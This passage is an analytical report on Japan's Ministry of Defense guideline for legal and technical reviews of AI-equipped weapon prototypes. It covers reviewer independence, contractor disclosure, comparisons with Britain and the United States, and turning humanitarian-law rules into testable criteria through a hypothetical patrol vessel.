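# Technical review of high-risk AI-equipped defense systems: checking that legal and safety requirements hold in use

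## The Japanese guideline and what it asks of a high-risk system

Japan's Ministry of Defense requires a technical review of any prototype in which artificial intelligence can influence a weapon. Reviewers who know AI check whether the prototype has the functions that will keep its use lawful once military units operate it, and whether its developers have reduced its risks. The ministry set out these rules in version 1 of its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, issued in June 2025.

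AI here means machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that people wrote. The ministry gives this difference as its reason for a separate procedure. Skewed training data can lead a model to misjudge, people often cannot see how it reached an output, and it may behave in ways that nobody expected. An inspector can check an ordinary fire-control program against its specification, but a trained model contains no written rules to check, so most of the evidence has to come from testing it and from knowing what went into it.

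The ministry calls defense equipment that contains AI an "AI-equipped system". A "high-risk system" is an AI-equipped system that has passed a legal and policy review and whose AI output affects a function with destructive capability.

### Where the guideline comes from

Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first policy on AI in July 2024. It wanted to use more AI because ways of fighting were changing and because it had to get more out of its personnel as the population aged and shrank (Ministry of Defense, 2024). A one-page summary lists seven priority fields, including target detection and identification, command and control, and uncrewed vehicles (Ministry of Defense, 2024). According to the summary, AI supports human judgment and people must stay involved in its use. In the policy, the ministry also promised a guideline for research and development, which it published eleven months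 later.

The guideline also draws on Japan's position in international talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Governments have discussed these systems since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but they had not agreed on a definition when the guideline came out. In a working paper of May 2024, Japan said it would not develop or operate weapons whose use international or domestic law forbids. It also said that no country should be allowed to develop weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war), or lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The guideline turns these positions into a test for individual projects, called Requirement A.

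For the technical requirements, the ministry could look to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched this non-binding text in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. Its ten measures include legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The guideline's technical requirements include most of these measures in some form.

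The Ministry of Defense was motivated only partly by caution. In its overview slides, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), it wrote that it also wanted to give companies predictable rules and so get more AI into defense equipment. The ministry that runs the reviews therefore also wants the projects to succeed.

### Classification

A project office first has to determine whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. If it does not, the system counts as low-risk.

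A hypothetical uncrewed patrol vessel carries missiles and a model that labels the ships its cameras detect as warships or civilian vessels. An operator ashore uses the labels to choose targets. The labels influence how the missiles are used, so the system is high-risk even though a person fires them. If the only AI on board instead predicted when the engine would need a new part, its output would not affect the missiles, and the system would be low-risk although the vessel is armed.

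Some cases between these two are harder to classify. A model that only steers the vessel still determines where the missiles are, and so what they can hit. The guideline does not define "affect", so a project office could argue this case either way. The classification also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, because the question concerns destructive functions *within the system* that includes the equipment. Headquarters software that proposes targets has no warhead. It is low-risk if the system is only the software, but not if the system also includes the missile batteries that act on its proposals. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but the wording does not require it.

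A low-risk system skips both reviews. Instead, the project office checks the system itself at ordinary progress meetings, using the same technical questions that reviewers use for high-risk systems. The classification is therefore important, because neither the lawyers nor the AI specialists review a high-risk system that is misclassified as low-risk. The guideline specifies who conducts each review but not who classifies the system.

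Every other system goes to the legal and policy review. If the reviewers find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels the research and development. If they find it eligible, it becomes a high-risk system and moves on to the technical review. Newcomers can misread the "high-risk" label, which applies only to systems that have already passed the legal and policy review.

### The legal and policy review

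Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including Japan, to conduct a legal review of a weapon before they acquire or adopt it. In this review, the state itself examines whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

The Japanese review of AI-equipped systems takes place before the project starts, when only a plan exists. The reviewers, who include legal experts and the responsible offices, meet to make the overall decisions on such systems. They examine the operational concept, which describes what the system is for, who uses it, where and how. Requirement A has two parts, and the legal part, A-1, covers four rules of humanitarian law.

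- **Unnecessary suffering.** A weapon must not injure combatants beyond what its military purpose needs. AI changes little here, because the injury depends on the warhead and not on the software that aims it.
- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former. For the patrol vessel, this is the rule that a wrong label puts at risk.
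- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, an attack is forbidden if the civilian harm that one would expect from it is excessive next to the concrete and direct military advantage. A correct label does not settle this. A warship moored beside a ferry is still a warship.
- **Precaution.** From the choice of a target until the attack itself, those in charge must take steps to prevent indiscriminate attacks and keep civilian harm to a minimum. In practice somebody needs the time and the means to check again and to call the attack off.

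The last question under A-1 covers all other requirements of humanitarian law, other applicable international law, and domestic law. The ministry acknowledges that none of these requirements is specific to AI, but it included A-1 in the guideline because compliance with humanitarian law has been a main point of dispute in the international talks.

The English version, which the Ministry of Defense calls provisional, words A-1 as a ban on projects that are "non-compliant" with the law. The Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, is closer to a ban on projects *for which compliance cannot be ensured*. The difference is slight, but the Japanese wording is more useful for machine learning. A model that sometimes mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is not in itself illegal. Whether its users can ensure lawful attacks with it depends on how often it errs and what happens after an error.

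Part A-2 rules out lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Reviewers check whether the concept leaves room for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and keeps the system within a responsible human chain of command. A-2 does not ban autonomy in general, and the ministry sees benefits, such as fewer human errors and smaller crews, in autonomous weapons that keep people involved. The guideline does not define how much judgment is appropriate, so reviewers have to decide, for example, whether a person who can veto an attack within five seconds is exercising judgment.

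The ministry describes A-2 as its current policy stance, which it may revise if the international talks lead Japan to new ideas. In those talks, governments failed to agree on opening negotiations for legally binding rules and will keep drafting a text until 2028, according to *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), a news article by 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) on the ministry's newest AI document.

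### The technical review

Approval under Requirement A is based on a concept. The patrol vessel's planners may write that it will attack only warships, and the lawyers may find nothing wrong with that. But the vessel that engineers eventually build may be unable to tell a warship from a car carrier in fog with salt on the lens. The technical review checks whether the system can do what its planners promised. Its criteria are the seven elements of Requirement B, which break down into 17 questions.

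| Element | What reviewers look for | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Operators can step in and control the system at the right moment, and know which tasks and duties are theirs | 3 |
| B-2 Operator understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves, have protection against relying on it too much, and can get faults corrected | 3 |
| B-3 Fairness | Developers have stated what they require of a fair dataset and keep the model's bias within an acceptable level | 2 |
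| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Records of data, methods and algorithms allow a later check, and a specific person is accountable | 2 |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Tests use varied measures and realistic data; connected equipment stays reliable; the design allows for maintenance and security | 5 |
| B-6 Safety | A safety mechanism lowers the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents | 1 |
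| B-7 Compliance with law | Measures keep the system within international law, domestic law and internal regulations when in use | 1 |

Reviewers put these questions to the project office at milestones, and the guideline names four: before the project starts, before design approval, before testing begins and before operational use. The list is open-ended, so a long project could have more. The reviewers are ministry staff with expert knowledge of AI, who call on outside experts when they need them.

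No prototype exists at the first milestone, and usually none exists at the second, design approval. At both, reviewers judge documents and intentions, much as the lawyers did. They can expect measurements of the system itself only from the third milestone on. The same question therefore calls for a different kind of answer at each milestone. To answer "Is a safety mechanism designed?", reviewers would look at a plan at the first milestone and a drawing at the second. By the fourth, they would want to see that the mechanism works.

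The questions are general and have no pass marks. Three of the 17 ask only whether the project has considered data that simulate operations, security controls, and measures against breaking the law in use. A project office that read them literally could answer yes to all three with the minutes of a meeting. The question about breaking the law is the only one in B-7, although B-7 is where the law comes back into a review that engineers conduct.

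The Japanese text also gives one of the B-5 questions in two versions. The appendix, which matches the questions to tools from the US Department of Defense, has a longer version that includes the effects of retraining the model during operation. The main table omits retraining, and the English translation omits it throughout. The longer version may be left over from an earlier draft. A project office that works only from the table will not see the part about retraining.

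A project that fails the legal and policy review ends, but the guideline states no consequence for a project that does badly in the technical review. The closest it comes is in the appendix of the Japanese text, where the ministry advises project offices to work out a suitable response to the risks that the answers reveal and then continue development. A "no" in the technical review therefore appears to lead to repairs rather than the end of the project. The ministry left the detailed procedures and the institutional setup to separate rules, which may contain more on this.

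### What the guideline covers and what it misses

The guideline is a ministry document without the force of law. The ministry describes it as a standard that those who plan and run research projects "should comply with", but allows each project to adapt the design. The ministry also calls the text a living document, to be updated as AI changes.

The guideline covers equipment from the concept stage to the end of research and development, and applies mainly to projects that build a prototype. The operating units then take over risk management, once the developers have verified the system well enough for the units to maintain it.

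For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry promised only to consider individual responses based on how far each had progressed. This exception is larger than it looks. Japan's 2025 fiscal year had already begun in April, and the overview slides name four projects as examples of the ministry's research on AI-equipped systems, without sorting them by risk.

| Project | Fiscal years | Position when the guideline appeared |
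|---|---|---|
| Long-endurance underwater vehicle technology | 2019–2024 | Finished |
| AI for uncrewed aircraft | 2022–2027 | Under way |
| Multipurpose uncrewed surface vessel for combat support | 2024–2030 | Under way |
| Uncrewed ground vehicle systems | 2025–2027 | In its first year |

At least two of the three ongoing projects had therefore begun before anyone could hold a review "before the project starts". The surface vessel most deserves attention because it has the longest time left to run. In its fiscal 2026 budget summary, *令和８年度予算の概要* (2026), the Ministry of Defense also counts research on the vessel among the year's advances.

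The other gap is purchased equipment. The Ministry of Defense plans a layered coastal defense of uncrewed systems called SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense). The ministry's briefing *防衛力の変革の方向性②／同志国との連携* (March 2026) lists 100.1 billion yen for uncrewed systems in the draft budget for fiscal 2026 and sets fiscal 2027 as the year SHIELD is to take shape. Because the surface vessel research runs until fiscal 2030, SHIELD will have to rely heavily on equipment that the ministry can buy.

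The Ministry of Defense's request for the following year, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), shows the same pattern. The ministry wants to acquire drones for attack, surveillance and targeting. It also wants a system that helps commanders select targets, which it plans to field early by using existing foreign technology. None of these purchases is a prototype project. On the guideline's wording, the 17 questions don't apply to a drone that the ministry buys ready-made, even if its software picks out the targets. The ministry's general commitment not to introduce unlawful equipment does cover purchases, and other rules may too, but the milestone reviews are for research and development. A small general-purpose ground vehicle in the same request is a development project, so it could go through every step from the beginning if it carries AI.

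The ministry also faces calls to move faster. In April 2026 its Defense Science and Technology Board (2026) published a report on promoting AI in command support and uncrewed systems. The board pointed to the United States, which it believes has clearly turned toward missions that assume the use of AI. The report carries a notice that it does not represent the ministry's official view.

### The Defense AI Vision of November 2026

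On 27 November 2026 the ministry revised the policy from which the guideline had sprung. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi had announced the step twelve days earlier and, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, defended a revision after only two years on the ground that AI changes so quickly. The new document, the Defense AI Vision, has five principles:

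1. People hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and rests on law and rules.
3. Systems are safe, reliable and transparent, and people can account for them.
4. Japan secures the ability to go on using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Adoption starts from the mission, happens quickly and leads to continuous improvement.

The Vision's language on human control is firmer than that of the 2024 policy, which said that human involvement must be ensured. The Vision says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. It also repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

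Along with the firmer wording, the ministry wants to change how people oversee AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. People would set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and step in when necessary, rather than merely check its output. The ministry presents this as more control, and it would be for a system that nobody understood well enough to question. But it could also mean that nobody looks at each output any more. A reviewer deciding under B-1 whether operator involvement is "appropriate" could cite the Vision to support either answer.

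The third principle bears most directly on the technical review. The ministry now holds that an AI system's performance can change after introduction. It calls for tests beforehand, monitoring during operation, periodic re-evaluation, checks at every update and, where necessary, a return to the previous version. The guideline applies only until the end of research and development, so most of these measures fall outside it. For equipment that uses AI, the Vision refers to the relevant rules, which must include the guideline.

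The Vision gives no budget figures or dates. Those will come in an implementation plan, which Koizumi promised to draw up quickly on the basis of Japan's three main security documents, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV in *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*. The government aims to finish rewriting those documents by the end of 2026. The implementation plan should also show for which missions, and at which stages of them, a person must supervise and be able to intervene. Until it appears, reviewers have to decide for themselves what level of human judgment is appropriate.

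## Who carries out the review: internal specialists, external experts and contractors

Two groups of ministry staff review a high-risk system. An "internal AI meeting" does the legal and policy review and an "internal expert meeting" does the technical review, according to a chart in the ministry's English overview, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025). Jiji Press reported in June 2025 that the internal AI meeting centers on the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency, the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment.

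| | Legal and policy review | Technical review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing body | Internal AI meeting, centered on the acquisition agency | Internal expert meeting |
| Members | Include legal experts and the responsible offices | Ministry staff who know AI |
| Who answers the questions | Project office | Project office |
| Outside opinions | No provision for them | External experts, "as necessary" |
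| When | Before the project starts | At several milestones |
| Result | The project goes ahead or the ministry cancels it | Findings about risk, with no stated power to stop the project |

The guideline does not specify how many members either meeting has, who chairs it, who appoints the members or how they resolve disagreements.

This division of labor could leave later reviews without a lawyer. Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote in the guideline that it will keep confirming Requirement A, the legal and policy requirements, at later milestones until development ends, but it assigned lawyers only to the meeting before the project starts. Suppose tests show that the hypothetical patrol vessel's false-warship rate, the share of civilian vessels that the system wrongly marks as warships, triples in fog. AI specialists can confirm the number and judge whether more training data would lower it,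 but whether units could still use the vessel lawfully in fog is a question for a lawyer.

The simplest fix is to let the technical meeting send such a finding back to the legal meeting. The ministry's separate procedural rules may already provide for this. If they don't, the project office should agree on a procedure before the first milestone, because that will be harder once there is a bad result to discuss.

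### What internal specialists and external experts can contribute

Internal specialists know what the system is for. They can talk to the crews who will use it and look at data that the ministry can't show to outsiders, such as recordings of foreign warships. For the patrol vessel, they might notice that the test images contain no fishing fleets, although the vessel would patrol waters full of them. An outside researcher who didn't know the vessel's patrol area would probably accept the images.

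These specialists are probably scarce. The Ministry of Defense budgeted about 118 million yen in fiscal 2025 for a program that pays for outside AI advisers and trains internal staff in AI. The draft budget for SHIELD's uncrewed systems a year later was roughly 850 times as large, though this gives only a sense of scale because the ministry may also train AI staff under other budget lines. In April 2026, the Defense Science and Technology Board pointed out that the ministry's AI research is dispersed among several bodies, even though the ministry has a team for promoting AI. If specialists are scarce, one who questions the vessel's project office this year may have worked beside its engineers last year.

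The Ministry of Defense gave a fairly narrow reason for consulting external experts, which is that a review may need advanced knowledge of how to keep AI systems safe and control their quality. At the end of the Japanese appendix, the ministry described these experts more fully as people who know about past failures in AI development, follow new techniques, and understand AI's characteristics and vulnerabilities. It also recommends looking up past cases in a database of AI incidents.

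The ministry's own AI projects are probably too few and too recent to teach its staff much about how AI systems fail. An engineer who has spent ten years on driver-assistance cameras will have seen camera models fail in far more ways than someone who has worked on two prototypes.

For the patrol vessel, reviewers could usefully send these questions outside:

- Can the tests support the false-warship rate that the developers state? A statistician could often answer this from the number of trials and the way the developers chose them, without seeing a single secret image.
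- How could an enemy fool the model? People who study attacks on AI will know newer tricks than the project office does, such as paint patterns that confuse a classifier.
- Would the safety mechanism still work if the model failed? It might not if both depend on the same camera.
- Can a person really check a label in the time that the design allows? Researchers who study how people work with machines can test this.

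The ministry should answer other questions itself. Outsiders can't say much about how foreign warships behave or where the vessel will patrol, and deciding how much human judgment Japan wants before an attack is a matter of policy.

The words "as necessary" let the ministry decide when to consult experts. This is a weak rule because people often don't notice what they don't know. It would be safer to write down in advance when the meeting must consult an expert: when no member has worked with the type of model under review, when the only evidence comes from the contractor, or when the reviewers and the project office disagree about what a test result means.

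### What makes an external opinion count

Reviewers learn very little from a professor who listens to a forty-minute presentation and finds it sound, even though the minutes will show that they consulted an expert.

The expert needs access to the results themselves, sorted by weather, distance and type of ship, to be useful. Some of these results will be secret, so the ministry has to find experts with a security clearance or prepare a version without the sensitive parts.

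The expert also needs time. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military, had companies fill in worksheets about responsible AI. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* puts the effort at roughly two to six hours per worksheet at each stage, varying widely with the project's risk. An outsider checking the answers will need longer than the companies needed to describe their own systems.

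Reviewers should put their question to an adviser in writing and get a written answer. The question should be specific, such as "Do these 400 trials support a false-warship rate below 2% in fog?", because "Is the system safe?" invites a vague reply. If the reviewers go against the advice, they should record that and their reasons, so that people reviewing the system at later milestones know someone objected.

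An external expert's other work can also create a conflict of interest. The ministry's chart labels external experts as "private sector", which may just be a loose term for anyone outside government. But some of the people who know most about military AI will work for companies that sell it, perhaps to the project under review or a rival one. The ministry's paid advisers have supported its AI policy and projects since fiscal 2020, so an adviser who later reviewed one of those projects could end up checking their own advice. Before sharing any documents, reviewers should ask every expert to declare such ties.

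The Ministry of Defense already has a model for a more formal arrangement. Its acquisition agency has an external evaluation committee for research and development, under rules the agency amended in July 2023. The committee is organizationally independent, consults academics and other outsiders on technical matters, and reports its evaluation in writing. It aims to improve how the agency plans and runs future projects and does not clear individual weapons, but the technical review could adopt its formal independence and written report.

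### The criticism of June 2025

When the ministry published the guideline, Jiji Press reported doubts about whether officials could be objective in reviewing their own ministry's projects. It also noted that the Foreign Ministry does not take part in the reviews, and that how well they work depends on how much companies disclose.

Asked about the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Defense replied that the two ministries routinely share their discussions and views on lethal autonomous weapons. That answer is somewhat incomplete, because a general exchange of views does not let diplomats see a particular design. The Foreign Ministry submitted the 2024 paper behind Requirement A to the United Nations, according to a Kyodo report in Japan Today, *Japan sets guidelines for expansion of AI-controlled defense systems*. Yet the diplomats who presented Japan's position have no seat in the meeting that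 applies it to real projects. This is mainly a problem for the legal and policy review, since diplomats would have little to add on technical questions such as whether a camera works in fog.

The doubts about objectivity are more serious for the technical review. The ministry hears from external experts during that review, but as Jiji Press pointed out, it alone judges whether a project is appropriate.

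The ministry has good reasons to keep the decision inside, since outsiders can't see all the data and the ministry has to answer for the weapon afterward. An internal reviewer can also be independent of a project. Britain's Defence Safety Authority, for example, is part of the Ministry of Defence. That independence depends on whether the reviewers and the project office have the same boss. By that measure, the internal AI meeting looks weaker than the internal expert meeting, because the agency at the center of the AI meeting also develops equipment. The guideline doesn't bar a project's managers or their superiors from either meeting.

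### What contractors have to disclose

Contractors build much of what the reviewers judge and hold much of the evidence. The Japan News, in *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025), reported that Japan's Defense Ministry would require contractors to disclose their algorithms and other relevant information. Jiji Press reported only that the ministry might ask for training data and algorithms. Because the guideline has no legal force, the ministry would probably write disclosure terms into contracts.

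A senior ministry official told Jiji Press that the ministry would seek a balanced solution in talks with the defense industry, including on how to protect companies' intellectual property. The ministry had wanted to give companies predictability, but this left those preparing bids that summer unable to know how much of their work they would have to show.

American experience suggests that the conflict over intellectual property may be smaller than it sounds. In 2022 eleven companies tried out the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets on prototype projects. Some worried that the questions touched on proprietary material, and one was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because the answer might reveal something about its algorithm. The unit promised to keep the answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. It also explained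 that it needed only a description of the metrics the company used in training and deployment, not the source code, which was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for answering the question. According to the unit, this resolved all the company's concerns.

Eleven companies is a small group, and the account comes from the office that ran the trial. A weapon review also needs more than a description of metrics. Japanese reviewers could learn from it how the contractor measured the false-warship rate, but not whether the test images were too easy.

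Some companies at first sent the unit answers too short to show whether the project complied. Most of those that reached the deployment stage were slow or hesitant to explain how they run and update their models unless they had to. The unit recommended listing the responsible AI work among the contract's tasks from the beginning, so that companies can plan for it and price it. It also wanted to ask about responsible AI in the call for bids, because it had noticed that companies with a good grasp of the subject tended to do better overall.

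In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue that the contract is a critical opportunity because it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. They want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols. They also argue that governments need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims.

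The dispute over disclosure is easier to resolve if the ministry can test the finished model itself. By running the model on images that the contractor has never seen, it can measure the false-warship rate without any source code. Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot along these lines, the AI Model Arena, with the British company Advai in November 2025. Goussac and Boulanin describe it as a standard platform for evaluating models against the defense ministry's benchmarks. Such tests can miss a weakness that an attacker planted in the training data, because it might never show up in ordinary images, so reviewers still need to know where the data came from.

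The contract for the patrol vessel should give the ministry the right to run the model on the ministry's own data and to receive all test results, including those from failed runs. It should also allow external experts to read the contractor's documents. The Defense Innovation Unit's promise to ask for permission each time worked well enough for its purposes, but in a weapon review it would let the company decide whether an outside expert sees the evidence.

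All of this has to be settled early, because by the second milestone, design approval, the company will normally have signed its contract and any new demand will cost money. The ministry also has a strategic reason to insist on this. In its Defense AI Vision of November 2026, it aimed to avoid excessive dependence on particular vendors, The Straits Times reported. If only the contractor can explain how a model behaves, the ministry will find it difficult to replace the contractor.

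### How Britain and the United States organize it

Unlike Japan, which relies on meetings, Britain relies on named individuals. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organizations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the police force that guards defense sites, that have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer ensures that their organization has suitable AI processes, and submits an annual statement with evidence that an auditor could check.

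The officers do not test or certify systems. Project teams manage most risks at the lowest appropriate level, while novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may need approval from very senior people, including ministers. An officer therefore cannot replace a review meeting. The statement always carries someone's name, but each officer vouches for their own organization, which is the same weakness Jiji Press found in Japan.

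Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, established in 2021, includes outsiders from universities, industry and civil society, some of them critics. By October 2025 it had met ten times. It has commented on draft policy and looked at real cases, but its role is advisory. These outsiders are the reviewers most independent of the ministry, but they have little involvement with individual weapons.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, every officer named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the main difficulty in their statement. Officers have often borrowed technical experts who had other jobs, which worked for some projects but won't be enough as the use of AI grows. Organizations also complained of inconsistent contract terms. Japan is setting up its reviews with fewer published details and should expect at least the same problems.

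The Defense Innovation Unit tried to keep its process light but still found that it needed considerable staff. Each project had a program manager and a technical specialist, supported by a separate responsible AI team. After deployment, the Pentagon in many cases had neither the people nor the tools to monitor a company's system and relied on the company to do it.

The Pentagon also has a test office that is far more independent, at least formally. The president appoints the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with the Senate's consent, and the director reports on major weapons to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's staff. The director kept the same legal powers but had fewer people to read test plans and question results. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first"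 force. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how the Pentagon reconciles rapid adoption of AI with thorough legal, safety and ethical review.

Ukraine has gone furthest in buying quickly. Its military units can choose from more than 1,000 products on a state-run online market. Every product reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review first, but too few details are public to judge how independent the reviewers are.

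### A practical test of independence

To judge how independent a review is, it is more useful to ask who appoints the reviewers, who can stop the project, and who sees the raw results than to consult an organization chart.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who can stop the project | Who sees the raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, legal and policy review | Not in the guideline | The ministry, if the meeting finds the project ineligible | Nobody, as there are none yet |
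| Japan, technical review | Not in the guideline | Not in the guideline | Depends on the contract |
| UK Senior Officers | Each organization nominates its own | Not the officer; some uses need senior or ministerial approval | Mainly project teams and technical experts |
| US operational test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | Not the office, but full production of a major weapon has to wait for its report | The office, as far as its staff can keep up |

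Anyone judging a Japanese review can ask the people involved the same questions. For appointments, the question is whether anyone responsible for the project's budget or schedule chose the reviewers. If the manager of the surface vessel program picked them, they may be lenient even if nobody tells them to be.

Whether reviewers can stop a project may depend more on how its milestones are approved than on the formal powers of the review meeting. Somebody has to sign off on the design and on the start of testing. If that person can't sign while a serious objection is open, the reviewers can stop the project in practice. Otherwise they are only advisers, though requiring written reasons for overruling them would still help.

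The easiest question to check is whether the reviewers have seen the raw results. One way is to ask them to describe a civilian ship that the model mistook for a warship, and the weather at the time. Reviewers who have seen only a percentage won't be able to answer.

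## Before the project starts: turning legal rules into criteria that can be tested

The first technical review takes place before a prototype exists, so the reviewers have nothing to test. The most useful thing they can do is decide what later tests must show. Otherwise, the project office will choose its standard after seeing the results, and will probably choose one the prototype already meets.

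### What the 17 questions leave open

Of the 17 questions in the technical review, ten concern whether the project office has designed or considered something, and five concern whether it has defined or clarified something, such as the operator's responsibility. Only the other two come close to measurement: whether testers use a variety of metrics, and whether the model's bias stays within "an acceptable level". The Ministry of Defense gives no figure for that level, and the lawyers' questions under Requirement A contain none either.

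The variety of the equipment is a good reason to leave numerical limits out of the criteria. Overview slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense show uncrewed ground vehicles that carry supplies, transport patients, keep watch and destroy enemy vehicles, all under one project. A limit on wrongly identified targets would matter a great deal for destroying vehicles but would not apply to carrying supplies. A fixed limit would also become outdated, because a number that was hard for the best models of 2025 to meet might be easy by 2028, and a contractor who had met it would have no reason to do better.

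British regulators have the same difficulty with aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority warned in its notice on AI, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), of safety risks that are hard to quantify. It could not yet prescribe a way to resolve them, other than designing the rest of the system to contain them.

Reviewers may mistake a plan for proof. At the first milestone, they read that the patrol vessel will distinguish warships from civilian vessels, and they accept the requirement as met. The project office can cite that decision at design approval, and by the time a prototype exists, everyone may have forgotten that the decision was based only on a stated intention.

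Something similar happened with an aircraft that had no AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that equipment is safe to use. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the people who drew up the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, cites the inquiry.

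The ministry can avoid this and keep its flexibility if each project office has to set its own numbers. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Pentagon's AI office, propose such an arrangement for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Their process has no required level of performance or risk, but developers must set the criteria by which the people concerned will judge whether the system works and whether its risks are acceptable.

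The Japanese guideline does not explicitly require a project office to set numerical limits. But reviewers cannot confirm that bias stays within an acceptable level unless someone has written that level down. They can therefore ask for numbers at the first milestone without going beyond the guideline.

### From the operational concept to a test

The hypothetical patrol vessel shows what writing such a number involves. Suppose its model labels ships and proposes the warships as targets, and the operator ashore must approve any attack.

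The project office requires a false-warship rate of at most 1%, shown with 95% confidence in each of four conditions (day, night, bad weather and a crowded harbor approach). The figures are invented, but a real project office would need the same eight steps to set its own.

| Step | For the patrol vessel | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Operational concept | Find enemy warships in coastal waters and propose them to an operator ashore | Commanders and planners |
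| Operating conditions | Day, night, bad weather, crowded harbor approach | Operating units, with engineers |
| Hazard | The model marks a civilian vessel as a warship and the operator approves an attack on it | Engineers and operating units |
| Legal rule at stake | Distinction | Lawyers |
| Function that protects it | Classifying each vessel before proposing a target | Engineers |
| Measure | False-warship rate | Engineers, but lawyers settle what counts as civilian |
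| Threshold | At most 1% | Lawyers and commanders, using engineers' estimates |
| Evidence | Tests that show this with 95% confidence in each condition | Engineers and statisticians |

The order of the steps matters, because a project office that began with the legal rule would write "the system complies with the principle of distinction", which nobody can test. In the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from industry and defense ministries, developers first construct a realistic scenario and then work out which rules apply to it. The American toolkit on which the guideline's appendix draws has a similar sequence. According to Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, developers describe what they need in operational terms, turn that into functions, and turn the functions into technical specifications.

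Defining the operating conditions is the step that a contractor can most easily exploit. If nobody defines "bad weather", a test in drizzle will satisfy the requirement. The project office could define it as visibility below two kilometers or waves above two meters. The conditions also overlap. A crowded harbor approach at night belongs to two of them, and the model may do worse there than in its separate results for night and for harbors. Tradewind AI's checklist calls for the complete set of situations that users expect, which for this vessel probably includes the combination.

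In Britain the project team has to do this early. Under *JSP815 Element 7* (2026), a Ministry of Defence safety rulebook, the team sets out the proposed operating envelope during concept and design, as part of the safety case. Teams must also assess hazards in maintenance and training, not only in operation. For the patrol vessel, that would include the hazards when a technician tests the cameras in port while the missiles are on board.

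In war, the enemy deliberately changes the conditions a system operates in through concealment and deception, as the European Defence Agency points out. This weakens any list of conditions for military AI in a way that civil engineers mostly don't face. A commercial aircraft's operating conditions stay much the same because the rules it flies under change slowly and with notice. The patrol vessel's four conditions cover light, weather and traffic, but not an opponent who hides a warship in a fishing fleet.

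The same white paper gives low priority to some kinds of deception, such as painting tanks pink, because people will always invent new ones and AI still lacks more basic abilities. That is reasonable for pink tanks but less convincing at sea, where ships have long hidden among merchant traffic. Adding "deception" as a fifth condition wouldn't help much, though, because testers can't sample future tricks the way they can sample night images. The project office would do better to test known tricks one by one and report those results separately from the percentage.

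The next step is to identify hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. A German white paper, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), describes one that fits the patrol vessel almost exactly. In its scenario, a submarine's AI sorts the vessels around it into military and civilian. To show that the scenario was realistic, Anneken and colleagues ran a classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they treated as rather civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat".

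They then used a method that hides random parts of a picture and records how the scores change. The harpoon gun had raised the military score, and the rigging the civilian one. In their scenario, an officer zooms in, recognizes the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the way.

This is one photograph, chosen because it was difficult, so it shows how such an error arises but not how often. The paper describes whaling ships as rare and confined to a few regions, but Japan is one of those regions, so a Japanese project office should put them on its list.

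### Where the 1% comes from

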